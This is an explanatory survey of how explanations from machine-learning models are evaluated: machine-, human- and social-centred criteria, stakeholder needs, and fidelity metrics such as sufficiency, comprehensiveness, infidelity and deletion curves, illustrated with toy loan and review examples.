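# Judging the quality of AI explanations: machine-centred, human-centred and social-centred criteria

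## What AI explanations are and the three kinds of criteria for them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model produced an output, or how the model works in general. The information a person receives is called an explanation. A bank may attach one to a loan refusal, a hospital may display one beside a diagnosis, and engineers use them to look for faults in their models. People need explanations because a modern model such as a neural network computes its output from a very large set of numbers learned from data, and nobody can find the reason for an output by reading those numbers directly. Such a model is therefore called a black box.

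Researchers have been quicker to invent explanation methods than to check them. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked sensible. Some 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with people. Fewer than one in four of those studies recruited experts in the field where the system would be used.

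AI explanations can be judged by three kinds of criteria. A machine-centred criterion is a property computed from the model, the data and the explanation, without a human judge. A human-centred criterion needs participants, because it concerns what people understand, how satisfied they are, whether they trust the system or how well they decide with its help. A social-centred criterion concerns the legal, ethical or social consequences of explanations beyond the individual user. In bank lending, for example, the user is the loan officer, but the applicant has the most at stake and may never see the officer's screen.

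### The forms an explanation takes

A bank might score loan applicants with a simple model that adds two points for every 10,000 of yearly income and subtracts three for every missed payment. It approves applicants who score at least five points. An applicant who earns 30,000 and has missed one payment scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the bank refuses the loan.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Here the scores could be +6 for income and −3 for the missed payment. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute these scores for models that have no readable rule. When the input is an image, the parts are pixels or patches, and software usually overlays the scores on the image as a heatmap. If a model labels a photograph "bird", the heatmap might be brightest over the beak and wing.

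A rationale selects part of the input as the reason and leaves the rest out, without grading anything. Suppose a model classes the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" as positive. The rationale might be the last four words. (Nauta and colleagues file this form under "localization", a word that other authors use for a test of heatmaps.)

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a loan that the bank would have granted if the applicant's income had been 10,000 higher. This is also true of the toy bank, where the higher income would bring the score to 8 − 3 = 5 points, enough for approval. But the applicant would also have been approved without the missed payment, with six points. Both counterfactuals are correct, but they imply quite different advice for the applicant.

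Finally, an explanation can consist of reasons in words, such as "We refused the loan because of a recent missed payment." This form includes the reasons that language models give for their own answers. If a program produced the text by putting attribution scores into a template, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, advise evaluating the underlying scores. They reserve the term "natural language explanation" for text that a model generates. Unlike the other forms, such text may aim to justify an answer without showing how the model reached it. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a spring 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk by Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI. He treats an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, and adds that it need not reflect what the model did.

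Other forms include typical examples of a class and simple "surrogate" models that imitate a complicated one. Reviewers disagree about how to classify explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues put counterfactuals among explanations by example, while Nauta and colleagues give them no category of their own because a counterfactual can take any of the other forms. The examples above are all local, meaning they concern a single output, whereas a global explanation describes the model as a whole.

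### Model, method and explanation

The model, the method used to explain it and the resulting explanation are easy to confuse. In the notation of Nauta and colleagues, *f* is the model, *x* is an input and *f(x)* is the model's output. The explanation method is a second function, *e*, and its result, *e(f(x))*, is the explanation a person sees. For the photograph of the bird, *f* is the neural network, *e* might be Grad-CAM (a common algorithm for making heatmaps), and *e(f(x))* is the heatmap. Some models, like the toy bank's rule, are designed to provide their own explanations, and then *e* and *f* are the same.

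The separation matters because a heatmap can look odd for more than one reason. The network may have learned to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as the branches that birds sit on, and the method may be reporting this correctly. Or the network may be sound and the method faulty. Dembinsky and colleagues lay out the four combinations of good or bad model and true or false explanation, and point out that a viewer who judges by appearance draws the right conclusion only when the model is good and the explanation is true. In the worst case, a bad model and a false explanation produce a heatmap that looks fine.

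Fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. A plausible explanation may misrepresent the model, and engineers may find an implausible one very useful.

Fidelity usually cannot be measured by comparing an explanation with the correct one, because the correct one is unknown. A person can look at a photograph and label it "bird", but cannot tell from the photograph which pixels the network relied on, which is what the explanation method is meant to find out. The network's outputs do not determine the correct explanation either. Nauta and colleagues cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, one can construct another with identical outputs and arbitrarily different heatmaps.

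Even a fully readable model can be explained in more than one way. The loan applicant's scores of +6 for income and −3 for the missed payment measure influence against an applicant with no income and no missed payments. A typical customer earns 40,000, has missed no payments and scores eight. Compared with that customer, the applicant loses two points on income and three on the missed payment. Income now hurts the applicant instead of helping, but both attributions are correct because they use different comparisons. Methods for real networks also need a reference point. For images it is often a plain black picture, a choice that probably deserves more thought than it gets.

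Researchers can create cases where the correct explanation is known in two ways. They can train a model on artificial data in which only one feature is useful, then check whether the explanation identifies that feature. Nauta and colleagues describe one such dataset of computer-generated flowers that differ only in colour. This test works only if the model learned the intended feature, so the model must be highly accurate. Researchers can also apply the explanation method to a model whose rule is readable, treating it as a black box, and compare the explanation with the rule. Both tests can expose a bad method, but they don't provide the correct heatmap for a network already in use in a hospital.

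### The classification of 2025

Because there is no correct answer to compare an explanation with, people have proposed many indirect criteria. Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth told the Dagstuhl seminar that he had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, and that many of them overlapped or were the same property under two names. The criteria therefore need to be sorted.

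The three kinds of criteria follow the scheme in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, 2025). Four of the five authors work in mathematics and computer science at the University of the Balearic Islands and the fifth in private law. Their scheme is for health care and starts from the design framework in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018), which pairs different user groups' aims with evaluation methods.

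Their machine-centred list has five criteria. The first is fidelity, which they say is the most studied. Robustness, or stability, means that a slight change in the input should leave the explanation much the same. Complexity is the number of variables an explanation uses, and its complement, sparsity, means including only those that help predict the output. Localisation is the degree to which an explanation concentrates on a particular region of interest. Randomisation tests whether the explanation changes when the model's parameters or training labels are scrambled. If a heatmap stays the same, it does not reflect what the model learned.

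The human-centred criteria are mental models (the picture a user forms of how the system works), curiosity, reliability and trust. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues regard trust as central and define only that criterion, as a belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they have something to lose. Stumpf and colleagues would add satisfaction, mental effort and the joint performance of person and machine, and they treat actual understanding as a criterion separate from the feeling of having understood.

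The third class is the weakest. The introduction to the scheme calls it "social-centred issues", but its section is titled "Legal and Ethical Issues" and covers only those issues. The section describes the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR), its AI Act, and ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist that an expert group drew up for the European Commission. ALTAI has seven headings, from human oversight to accountability. Much of this material sets criteria for the AI system or the handling of personal data, and would apply unchanged to a system that gave no explanations.

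The paper offers no measure of social effects. The closest it comes is ALTAI's heading on societal and environmental well-being. In their worked example, a pneumonia detector for chest x-rays, the authors argue under this heading that the tool is too modest to have much effect on society or the climate. They may well be right, but they did not measure it. A measure would be something such as the share of wrongly refused applicants who get the decision reversed, compared between those who were given an explanation and those who were not.

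### Rival classifications

The best-known alternative is an older scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by who takes part and what task they do. The cheapest level involves no human participants and uses a formal proxy for the quality of the explanation, such as the sparsity of the model. The middle level gives ordinary people simplified tasks. In forward simulation, for example, a participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. At the top level, the intended users do their real work, so doctors would make diagnoses with a diagnostic system.

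Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels fit easily into the first two classes of the 2025 scheme, since the bottom level is machine-centred and the other two are human-centred. Later reviews have often merged the upper two levels, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) did. This leaves a two-way split between evaluation with people and evaluation without them, which *XAI Systems Evaluation* (2022) adopts and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) still finds in recent reviews. Neither the three-level scheme nor the two-way split has a class for consequences to society. Doshi-Velez and Kim do set an explicit condition on the bottom level, which the 2025 scheme lacks. They consider a proxy measure most appropriate once studies with people have validated it.

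Nauta and colleagues classify criteria by the property of an explanation they assess, regardless of who judges it. They list twelve properties, all beginning with "co". Six concern content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity. Compactness, composition and confidence concern presentation, and context, coherence and controllability concern the user. Some of these are narrower than the criteria in the 2025 list. Fidelity, for example, splits into correctness (nothing but the truth) and completeness (the whole truth). A heatmap that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct but is surely incomplete, while one that marks the entire image leaves nothing out but almost certainly has wrong scores. Most of the papers that measured any of the twelve properties measured only one or two, and those that measured just one often chose coherence,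 Nauta and colleagues' term for plausibility.

Dembinsky and colleagues published the largest inventory in January 2026. They examined 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept the 362 that proposed a new automatic metric or a variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the team condensed into 41 groups and sorted under seven desiderata, or desirable qualities. Two of these, parsimony and plausibility, make an explanation easy to take in. The other five are technical: coverage (an explanation exists for every case), fidelity, continuity, consistency (the same case gets the same explanation each time) and efficiency.

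Of the 41 groups, eighteen directly address fidelity, twelve plausibility, two coverage, two consistency and one efficiency. The authors found no accepted way to measure fidelity among the eighteen, and few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for a good score. The number of groups also varies by form of explanation. Twenty-five apply to feature attributions. The authors found published use of only two for explanations in words, though they think fifteen more could be adapted.

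| Question about the explanation | Amengual-Alcover and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the model? | Fidelity | Correctness, completeness | Fidelity |
| Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Robustness | Continuity | Continuity |
| Is it short and simple? | Complexity, sparsity | Compactness, covariate complexity | Parsimony |
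| Does it match what people expect? | Localisation | Coherence | Plausibility |
| What does it do for its user? | Mental models, curiosity, reliability, trust | Context, controllability | Outside the review, which covers automatic metrics only |
| Is it lawful and ethical? | GDPR, AI Act, ALTAI | Out of scope | Out of scope |

### Where the classes blur

Localisation, in the fourth row of the table, is hard to classify. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues count it as machine-centred, and the computation needs no human judge. Suppose the brightest part of an x-ray heatmap covers 100 pixels, a radiologist's outline of the diseased area covers 80, and they share 60. A common measure of overlap divides the shared area by the total area the two cover, which gives 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. But a person drew the outline, so the score measures how far the heatmap agrees with the radiologist. If the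 network has been relying on something outside the lung, a heatmap that shows this accurately will score close to zero.

For this reason Dembinsky and colleagues place localisation under plausibility. They add that some image collections are easy to game, because a heatmap that always highlights the centre will score well on them. But the same formula tests fidelity when it uses the coloured petals of the artificial flowers instead of the radiologist's outline, because the researcher then knows which region the model had to use. The most popular of the 41 groups, with 119 references, includes both human-marked and artificial data, so a high score on a "ground-truth" benchmark means little unless one knows which kind of data it used.

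Plausibility can be a human-centred or a machine-centred criterion, depending on whether one asks people how sensible explanations look or computes how well the explanations match what experts have already marked. A third option involves no people at any stage. *EXCODER* (2026), on explaining models that classify time series, follows the twelve properties and assesses coherence by the agreement between different explanation methods, although in the original scheme coherence concerns the user. Two methods can agree because they share a defect, and even if both are right about the model, their agreement does not indicate that a person would find the result reasonable.

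Complexity has the same problem to a lesser degree. Counting variables is mechanical, but the assumption that fewer are better for readers is sometimes wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports a study in which participants found some larger models easier to understand than smaller ones because the larger models gave them more of the information that mattered. For stability, too, someone has to decide when two inputs or two explanations count as similar.

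The distinction between objective and subjective measures does not match the one between machine-centred and human-centred criteria. *XAI Systems Evaluation* notes that some reviews call a measure subjective whenever people take part, while Mohseni and colleagues use both words for measures that involve people. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues describe their human-centred features as subjective, then recommend measuring trust by what users do. Whether a doctor followed a piece of advice can be recorded objectively, even though the measurement requires a doctor. Stumpf and colleagues handle this better by giving each criterion two labels, one for the source of the evidence (model or human) and one for its type (objective or subjective). They label actual understanding as human and objective, self-reported trust as human and subjective, and fidelity as model and objective, noting that fidelity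 may require ground truth verified by a human.

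## Deciding what an explanation must do, and for whom

An evaluation should start with a short written statement of who will receive the explanation, what they will do with it, and what it claims about the model. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) ask designers similar questions about who needs an explanation, what they need explained, and how it should reach them. The claim matters more to an evaluator than the delivery, because the claim could be false.

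An explanation's claim can easily be vague. The toy bank's attribution of −3 for the missed payment could mean that the applicant would score three points more without the missed payment, or that people who miss payments default more often. The bank's rule is enough to confirm the first reading, but confirming the second would require data about borrowers.

Even claims about the model alone can need different tests. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that wants to know whether the features in an explanation are enough to produce the prediction, and whether the model could have made the same prediction without a particular feature. Take the explanation "refused because of a missed payment". The missed payment was necessary for the refusal,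 because the applicant would have passed without it. But it was not sufficient, since an applicant with the same missed payment and an income of 40,000 scores five and passes. The explanation does well on the test of necessity and badly on the test of sufficiency, and the evaluator can only decide which result matters by referring to the purpose statement.

### One credit model, three recipients

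Suppose the bank replaces its points rule with a neural network trained on past loans. The network recommends refusing the same applicant, and three people want an explanation.

| Recipient | What they will do with it | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Look for faults and repair them | The network relies on these features across all applications |
| Loan officer | Accept or override one recommendation | These features led to the recommendation in this case |
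| Refused applicant | Contest the decision, or change something and reapply | With this change, the bank would approve the loan |

The developer might be looking for a column that staff filled in only after a borrower had defaulted, such as a debt-collection code. A network that relies on this column will perform very well on old loans but badly on new applicants, for whom the column is empty. The developer therefore needs fidelity above all, including completeness, because the fault may involve a feature that nobody suspects. Brevity matters little, since the developer has the time and tools to study a long explanation. Judging explanations by their plausibility would be harmful, because the one that exposes the code may look odd. To test an explanation method, the developer can train a copy of the network on data with such a column added and confirm that changing the column changes the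 output. The method fails the test if it ranks the column below features that make no difference to the output.

The loan officer needs an explanation that is readable in a few minutes and true of the case at hand. It doesn't need to list all the network's features, and the test is whether the officer overrides wrong recommendations and follows right ones, not whether the officer is satisfied. Suppose the bank runs a trial on 100 past loans with known outcomes, and the network is wrong about 20. Without explanations, officers override 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations and follow 70 of the 80 right ones, which makes 78 good decisions. With explanations, they override only 5 of the wrong ones but follow 78 of the right ones, which makes 83. Decisions improve overall, but officers catch fewer errors. If the purpose statement gives the officer the job of checking, this is a failure, but without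 a written statement the bank could report whichever result it preferred.

The applicant needs a counterfactual that is true, that anyone can understand, and that names something a person can change or dispute. It also has to stay true until the applicant reapplies. A ranking of all the features is unnecessary, and so is agreement with what loan officers expect. The obvious failure is an applicant who does what the explanation advised and gets a second refusal. This can happen even if the advice was right on the day. Under the old points rule, earning 10,000 more would have given the applicant just enough points, so that advice would have become worthless if the bank had raised the pass mark to six. The advice would also fail an applicant whose missed payment was a clerical error. It would be perfectly true, but the applicant should have been asking the bank to correct the record. (The law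 prescribes some of the content of a refusal notice whatever the applicant plans to do with it.)

When an explanation fails one of these tests, the bank will want to know why. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish three things to measure: the information itself, the understanding it produces, and whether the person's goal is met. Counting the officers' overrides measures only the goal, and can't show whether the attributions were false or the officers misread them. The bank should therefore also check the attributions' fidelity and quiz the officers on what the network relied on. A successful test can also mislead, because, as Speith and Langer warn, an explanation may raise trust merely by making an output look justified. When they sorted evaluation methods from an earlier review, they found none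 that measured a goal without participants, so even the explanation meant for a developer will eventually have to be tested with one.

### Asking people what they value

One could also ask recipients which properties they want. Wang, Liu and Goel (2025) did this in *"Good" XAI Design*, a formative study of how 87 end users from the general public responded to commonly recommended properties in everyday scenarios. Participants valued comprehensibility most. Contrastivity, or explaining why the model gave this output instead of another, may have had a negative effect overall.

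An earlier survey, *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), found a different ranking. Experts and end users both put fidelity first across a range of uses, especially for improving and auditing models. Comprehensibility became more important when people wanted to save time and mental effort, for example when judging whether to rely on a prediction in everyday use. The 87-user study had a similar setting, so the two results probably conflict less than they appear to.

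Neither result is enough to decide what an explanation of a credit decision must do. A refused applicant has a contrastive question (why a refusal rather than an approval?), and a finding about everyday scenarios is a poor reason to leave it unanswered. Preferences are also weak evidence about fidelity, so a bank should test fidelity even if its customers never ask for it.

Sometimes people don't want an explanation. *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective*, from the same laboratory as the 87-user study, reports that end users do not naturally accept explanations in their daily lives. If nobody can say what the recipient will do with an explanation, it may not be worth providing.

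### Stakeholders' needs or formal specifications

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) make the fullest case for starting from people's needs. They distinguish five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The loan officer is a user and the applicant is an affected party. They extracted 29 desiderata, or things stakeholders want from a system, from more than 100 publications and matched each to the people most likely to hold it. For example, developers want to find bugs, while affected parties want fairness. Some of the publications tested whether explanations help with these aims, but most only claimed that they would.

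Langer and colleagues argue that an explanation method succeeds to the extent that it satisfies such desiderata, and that it does so by improving people's understanding. Researchers should decide what a method is for before they invent it.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues also object to methods that start from an algorithm, but they propose a stricter alternative. They want researchers to state each explanation problem mathematically before anyone tries to validate a method for it. They point out that the inventors of LIME never defined which features it should highlight. If the algorithm's output is the definition of importance, no experiment can show that the algorithm is wrong.

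Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables. A suppressor carries no information about the prediction target, but it helps the model remove noise from another feature. In the simplest example, *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂, where *Y* is the target and the suppressor *X*₂ is independent of it. The best model recovers *Y* exactly by adding the two features, so it gives each a weight of one.

A bank could run into this if it wanted to know how much money applicants have just after payday (*Y*) but saw their balance only on the day they applied (*X*₁). If everyone spends at the same pace, the date determines how much they have already spent (*X*₂). An applicant with a balance of 400 who has spent 600 started with 1,000. Rich and poor people apply on every day of the month, so the date alone doesn't show who is well off, but the model needs it to work out the payday balance from the current one.

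A feature attribution will give the date a high score, which each recipient can misread. The developer may think the score reveals a fault and delete the date column, which makes the model worse. The applicant might receive a counterfactual in which *X*₂ is 600 higher and the loan is approved. But if the applicant waits until another 600 is spent, the balance also drops by 600, and the model's output stays the same.

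In a noisier example, the useless feature (the suppressor) can even outweigh the informative one. Haufe and colleagues plot data in which the noise in the two features has variances of 0.8 and 0.5. If the correlation between the noises is 0.8, their formula gives the informative feature a weight of 0.70 and the suppressor −0.71. A common fidelity test, which removes a feature and checks whether the model's performance drops, misses this problem because removing a suppressor does hurt performance.

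Haufe and colleagues propose a formal condition, the statistical association property, which requires any feature with a non-zero importance score to be statistically associated with the target. They consider it necessary, though not sufficient, for finding faults in models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions. LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and common versions of SHAP violate the property.

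However, the property is a condition on the data, whereas fidelity concerns the model. The bank's model does give *X*₂ a weight of one, and a developer who wants to drop unused columns needs to know that. Haufe and colleagues mention this use themselves. The score misleads only when someone reads it as a claim that the date predicts wealth, which is a good reason to write down what the score is meant to show.

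The two camps agree more than a reader would expect from the titles of their papers. Haufe and colleagues set out a six-step process that begins with interviews, questionnaires and panels to find out what stakeholders need. The next steps cover formal requirements, methods, theoretical analysis and tests on data with known answers, and the last covers qualities such as stability. They also concede that nobody can formally prove that a specification captures what the stakeholders meant.

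Langer and colleagues judge an explanation's success differently from Haufe and colleagues. Suppose loan officers make better decisions with a misleading attribution, perhaps because reading it slows them down. By Langer and colleagues' standard, the explanation has met a need, though not through the understanding they describe. Haufe and colleagues would not accept it as validated. They regard human judgement as insufficient on its own, and cite research in which people accepted an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. For the loan officer, better decisions arguably matter more than a correct attribution. But the developer and the applicant will act on the attribution itself, and if it is false they will fix the wrong thing.

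Formal work can also show what a bank cannot promise. Haufe and colleagues describe work by Karimi and colleagues, who defined the applicant's problem as finding the smallest intervention that changes the model's output. Solving this problem generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relations behind the data, which observational data cannot provide. An intervention that changes the model's output also may not make the applicant more likely to repay.

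### Tracing a distant aim back to tests

Accountability is harder to write as a formula. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, suggest breaking such aims down with a dependency graph. Each aim is a node, and arrows run from prerequisites to the aims that depend on them. An arrow from fidelity to accountability, for example, would mean that nobody can meaningfully pursue accountability until the explanations have fidelity. Experts draw the graph, then check whether each aim has a clear definition, a formal expression, an algorithm and a metric. Aims that lack any of these become research tasks.

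Zhang and colleagues work through two cases, a legal audit and human oversight to prevent harm. The second is close to the loan officer's job. The graph ends in two aims, responsibility and performance. A person can take responsibility for a decision only if they know enough about it, can influence the outcome, control their own actions and have intentions that fit their role. Zhang and colleagues translate these conditions into demands on explanations, which must, among other things, be understandable, fit the context and support timely action. These demands depend on more basic properties such as fidelity and stability.

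Evaluators can already test several of the nodes. They can check fidelity by perturbing inputs, stress-test stability on data that differ from the training data, and assess whether an explanation supports action by using a predefined protocol for intervening. Other nodes have formal definitions but no developed algorithms. One is "chronology", a preference for more recent causes, which requires causal information that current methods mostly lack. Understandability, effectiveness and fit to context lack precise definitions. These properties are the closest to the person doing the overseeing, so responsibility cannot be fully traced back to testable properties where the loan officer most needs it to be.

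Some of the arrows are also debatable. Zhang and colleagues make the robustness of the AI system ultimately depend on the robustness of its explanations, but a model can surely be robust without any explanations. Their general guideline treats properties of the system as prerequisites for properties of explanations, but the oversight case reverses this order. They acknowledge that the graphs rest on their own judgement, that other graphs are possible and that the approach lacks large-scale empirical validation.

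The arrows mark minimum conditions, which limits what a test at the bottom of the graph can establish. If the explanations fail a fidelity test, the bank's officers cannot responsibly rely on them. Even if the explanations pass, the bank still has to find out what its officers do with them.

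## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Most fidelity tests change the input and measure how the model's score changes. If an explanation is true, removing the features it names should have a predictable effect on the score. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct explanation or judge how sensible this one looks. But published formulas are based on different interpretations of what an explanation means, so two formulas can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

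In the formulas below, *f(x)* is the score the model gives its original output, such as the probability of the class it chose. The evaluator keeps measuring that class's score even when the altered input makes the model prefer another class.

### Rationales

The two standard measures for rationales come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. For a rationale *R*:

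sufficiency = *f(x)* − *f*(*R* alone)

comprehensiveness = *f(x)* − *f*(*x* without *R*)

Sufficiency takes the rationale to claim that its words are enough for the model to reach its answer. The evaluator deletes all the other words, and a low value is good because it means the score barely fell. Comprehensiveness takes the rationale to claim that the model depends on its words. Here the evaluator deletes the rationale itself, and a high value is good. (A language model's free-text reasons need other tests, because they don't select input words that one could delete.)

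An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A model gives the review "great, not bad" a positive score of 0.9. The table lists the model's score for every combination of the three words.

| great, not, bad | great, not | great, bad | not, bad | great | not | bad | no words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The rationale "great" has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, because "not bad" still scores 0.8 without it. The rationale "not" has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, since deleting it leaves "great bad". "Great" is the better rationale by sufficiency, where lower is better, and "not" is the better one by comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Both results are right about the model, because "great" is enough for a positive score,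 but so is "not bad", and "not" has little effect alone but reverses the effect of "bad".

Papers can use the same names for these measures but score them in different directions. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses both names for a version that only checks whether the predicted class changes. Its sufficiency score is 1 if the rationale alone gives the original prediction, so higher is better. If scores above 0.5 count as positive, "great" gets 1 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness, and "not" gets the reverse.

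To test a feature attribution with these measures, the evaluator must first turn it into a rationale by taking the highest-scoring words. DeYoung and colleagues did this at five lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and averaged the results. They also scored random rankings, which were essential for interpreting the results. On one dataset of sentence pairs, the best average sufficiency was 0.39, compared with 0.49 for random rankings. On film reviews, 0.39 would have been worse than the random rankings' score of 0.33.

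Their results also show that fidelity and plausibility can differ. On the film reviews, attention weights (which a network computes internally when it combines words) agreed with the human marks better than LIME did, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.19 against 0.13. On reports of medical trials, attention scored 0.51 for agreement with the human marks, compared with 0.01 for random rankings. Yet deleting the words it ranked highest made no more difference to the model's output than deleting random words. The model was poor at that task, so it may not have relied on any particular words.

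DeYoung and colleagues did not test fidelity for models in which one component selects a passage and a second sees only that passage. They regard the selected passage as a faithful rationale by construction. This is partly justified, since the second component cannot have used words it never received, but the passage doesn't explain why the first component chose it or what the second did with it.

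### Attributions

A rationale only names words, while an attribution also gives amounts, which can be wrong even if the ranking is right. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that checks the amounts:

infidelity = average of [ *I* · *φ* − ( *f(x)* − *f(x − I)* ) ]²

Here *φ* is the list of attribution scores and *I* is a change to the input, which the evaluator draws at random from a chosen set. Multiplying each feature's change by its attribution score and adding up the results gives *I* · *φ*, the predicted fall in the model's output. The formula subtracts the actual fall from this prediction and squares the difference, so an attribution that predicts every fall exactly has an infidelity of zero.

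Suppose each word in the invented review counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the evaluator removes one word at a time. The model's score falls by 0.1 without "great", 0.5 without "not" and 0.2 without "bad". An attribution that gives the words these values has an infidelity of zero. If a faulty program doubles the values, the errors are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and infidelity rises to (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.1.

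Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) define in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, would miss the fault:

faithfulness correlation = correlation, over subsets *S*, between the sum of *φ* in *S* and *f(x)* − *f*(*x* with *S* at baseline)

The evaluator sets several features to a baseline value, such as their average in the training data, and repeats this for many subsets of the same size. The test measures only whether subsets with larger total attribution scores cause larger falls in the model's output, so doubling every score leaves a perfect correlation of 1 unchanged. That is acceptable for a developer who wants to know which features to inspect first, but not for an applicant who takes "−3 points" literally.

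The size of the subsets can change the correlation considerably. Suppose the evaluator removes two words of the review at a time. The correct single-word scores predict falls of 0.6 for "great" and "not", 0.3 for "great" and "bad", and 0.7 for "not" and "bad". The actual falls are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the correlation drops from 1 to about −0.47. The drop comes mainly from "not bad", whose two words matter a good deal separately but can be removed together with almost no effect. With 50 features there are more than two million subsets of five, so evaluators test a random sample. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate from this sample may be inaccurate.

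Infidelity similarly depends on the choice of *I*. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explanation methods are each the best possible for some choice. If *I* is a tiny change to a single feature, the best explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. If *I* sets one feature at a time to zero, the best is occlusion, which scores features by the effect of removing them. If *I* uses a particular weighting of random subsets, the best is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. The choice of *I* may therefore decide which of these methods scores best, so an evaluator comparing them should base it on the purpose statement before seeing any results.

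A correct explanation can also fail this test if its scores are in the wrong units. The toy bank's rule adds two points per 10,000 of income, so an applicant with 30,000 gets six points from income. An explanation could reasonably report either the weight of 2 or the contribution of 6. If *I* removes all the income, which is three units of 10,000, the weight correctly predicts a fall of 3 × 2 = 6 points. If the evaluator puts the contribution into the formula instead, the prediction becomes 3 × 6 = 18. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

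### Deletion and insertion curves

Some tests use only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. For a deletion curve, the evaluator removes features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the model's score after each step. The explanation's claim is that losing its top features will destroy the score fastest, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. Here the claim is that the top features will bring the score back fastest, and a large area is good. With *K* equal steps, and with half weight for the first and last terms, the areas are:

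deletion = average of *f*(*x* without its top *k* features), for *k* = 0 to *K*

insertion = average of *f*(the top *k* features alone), for *k* = 0 to *K*

For the review, ranking the words "not", "great", "bad" gives deletion scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and an area of 0.40. Ranking them "great", "not", "bad" gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, and an area of 0.53. The ranking with "not" first therefore does better on deletion, but the one with "great" first does better on insertion, by 0.73 to 0.57. Both deletion curves rise at the end because the model scores a blank review higher than the word "bad" alone, and the area by itself doesn't show this.

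### Three choices behind the word "faithful"

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that such conflicts are to be expected. A faithful explanation represents the model accurately, but accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and neither a rationale nor an attribution comes with one. The evaluator has to supply the claim by choosing the altered inputs on which to run the model (the comparisons), the rule for which response counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and the way to combine the results into one number (the aggregation).

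| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale remains | The score should stay high | None, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Only the rationale is missing | The score should fall | None, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The predicted and actual falls should be equal | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets at baseline | The actual fall, paired with the sum of attribution scores | Correlation |
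| Deletion curve | Top features missing, in steps | The score should be low | Weighted average |
| Insertion curve | Top features restored, in steps | The score should be high | Weighted average |

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They also prove that the conflicts can arise even with an ordinary model. Their example has four on-or-off features, and turning one on never lowers the score. Of three attributions of the same output, one is best by infidelity, another by sufficiency and the third by comprehensiveness.

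Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure's formula defines a different quantity and computes it correctly. If the measures were instead imperfect gauges of a single quantity, better measurement would bring them together. The invented review supports Shanklin and colleagues, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict there even though it involves no sampling or noise. Whether a given measure is also reliable is a separate question.

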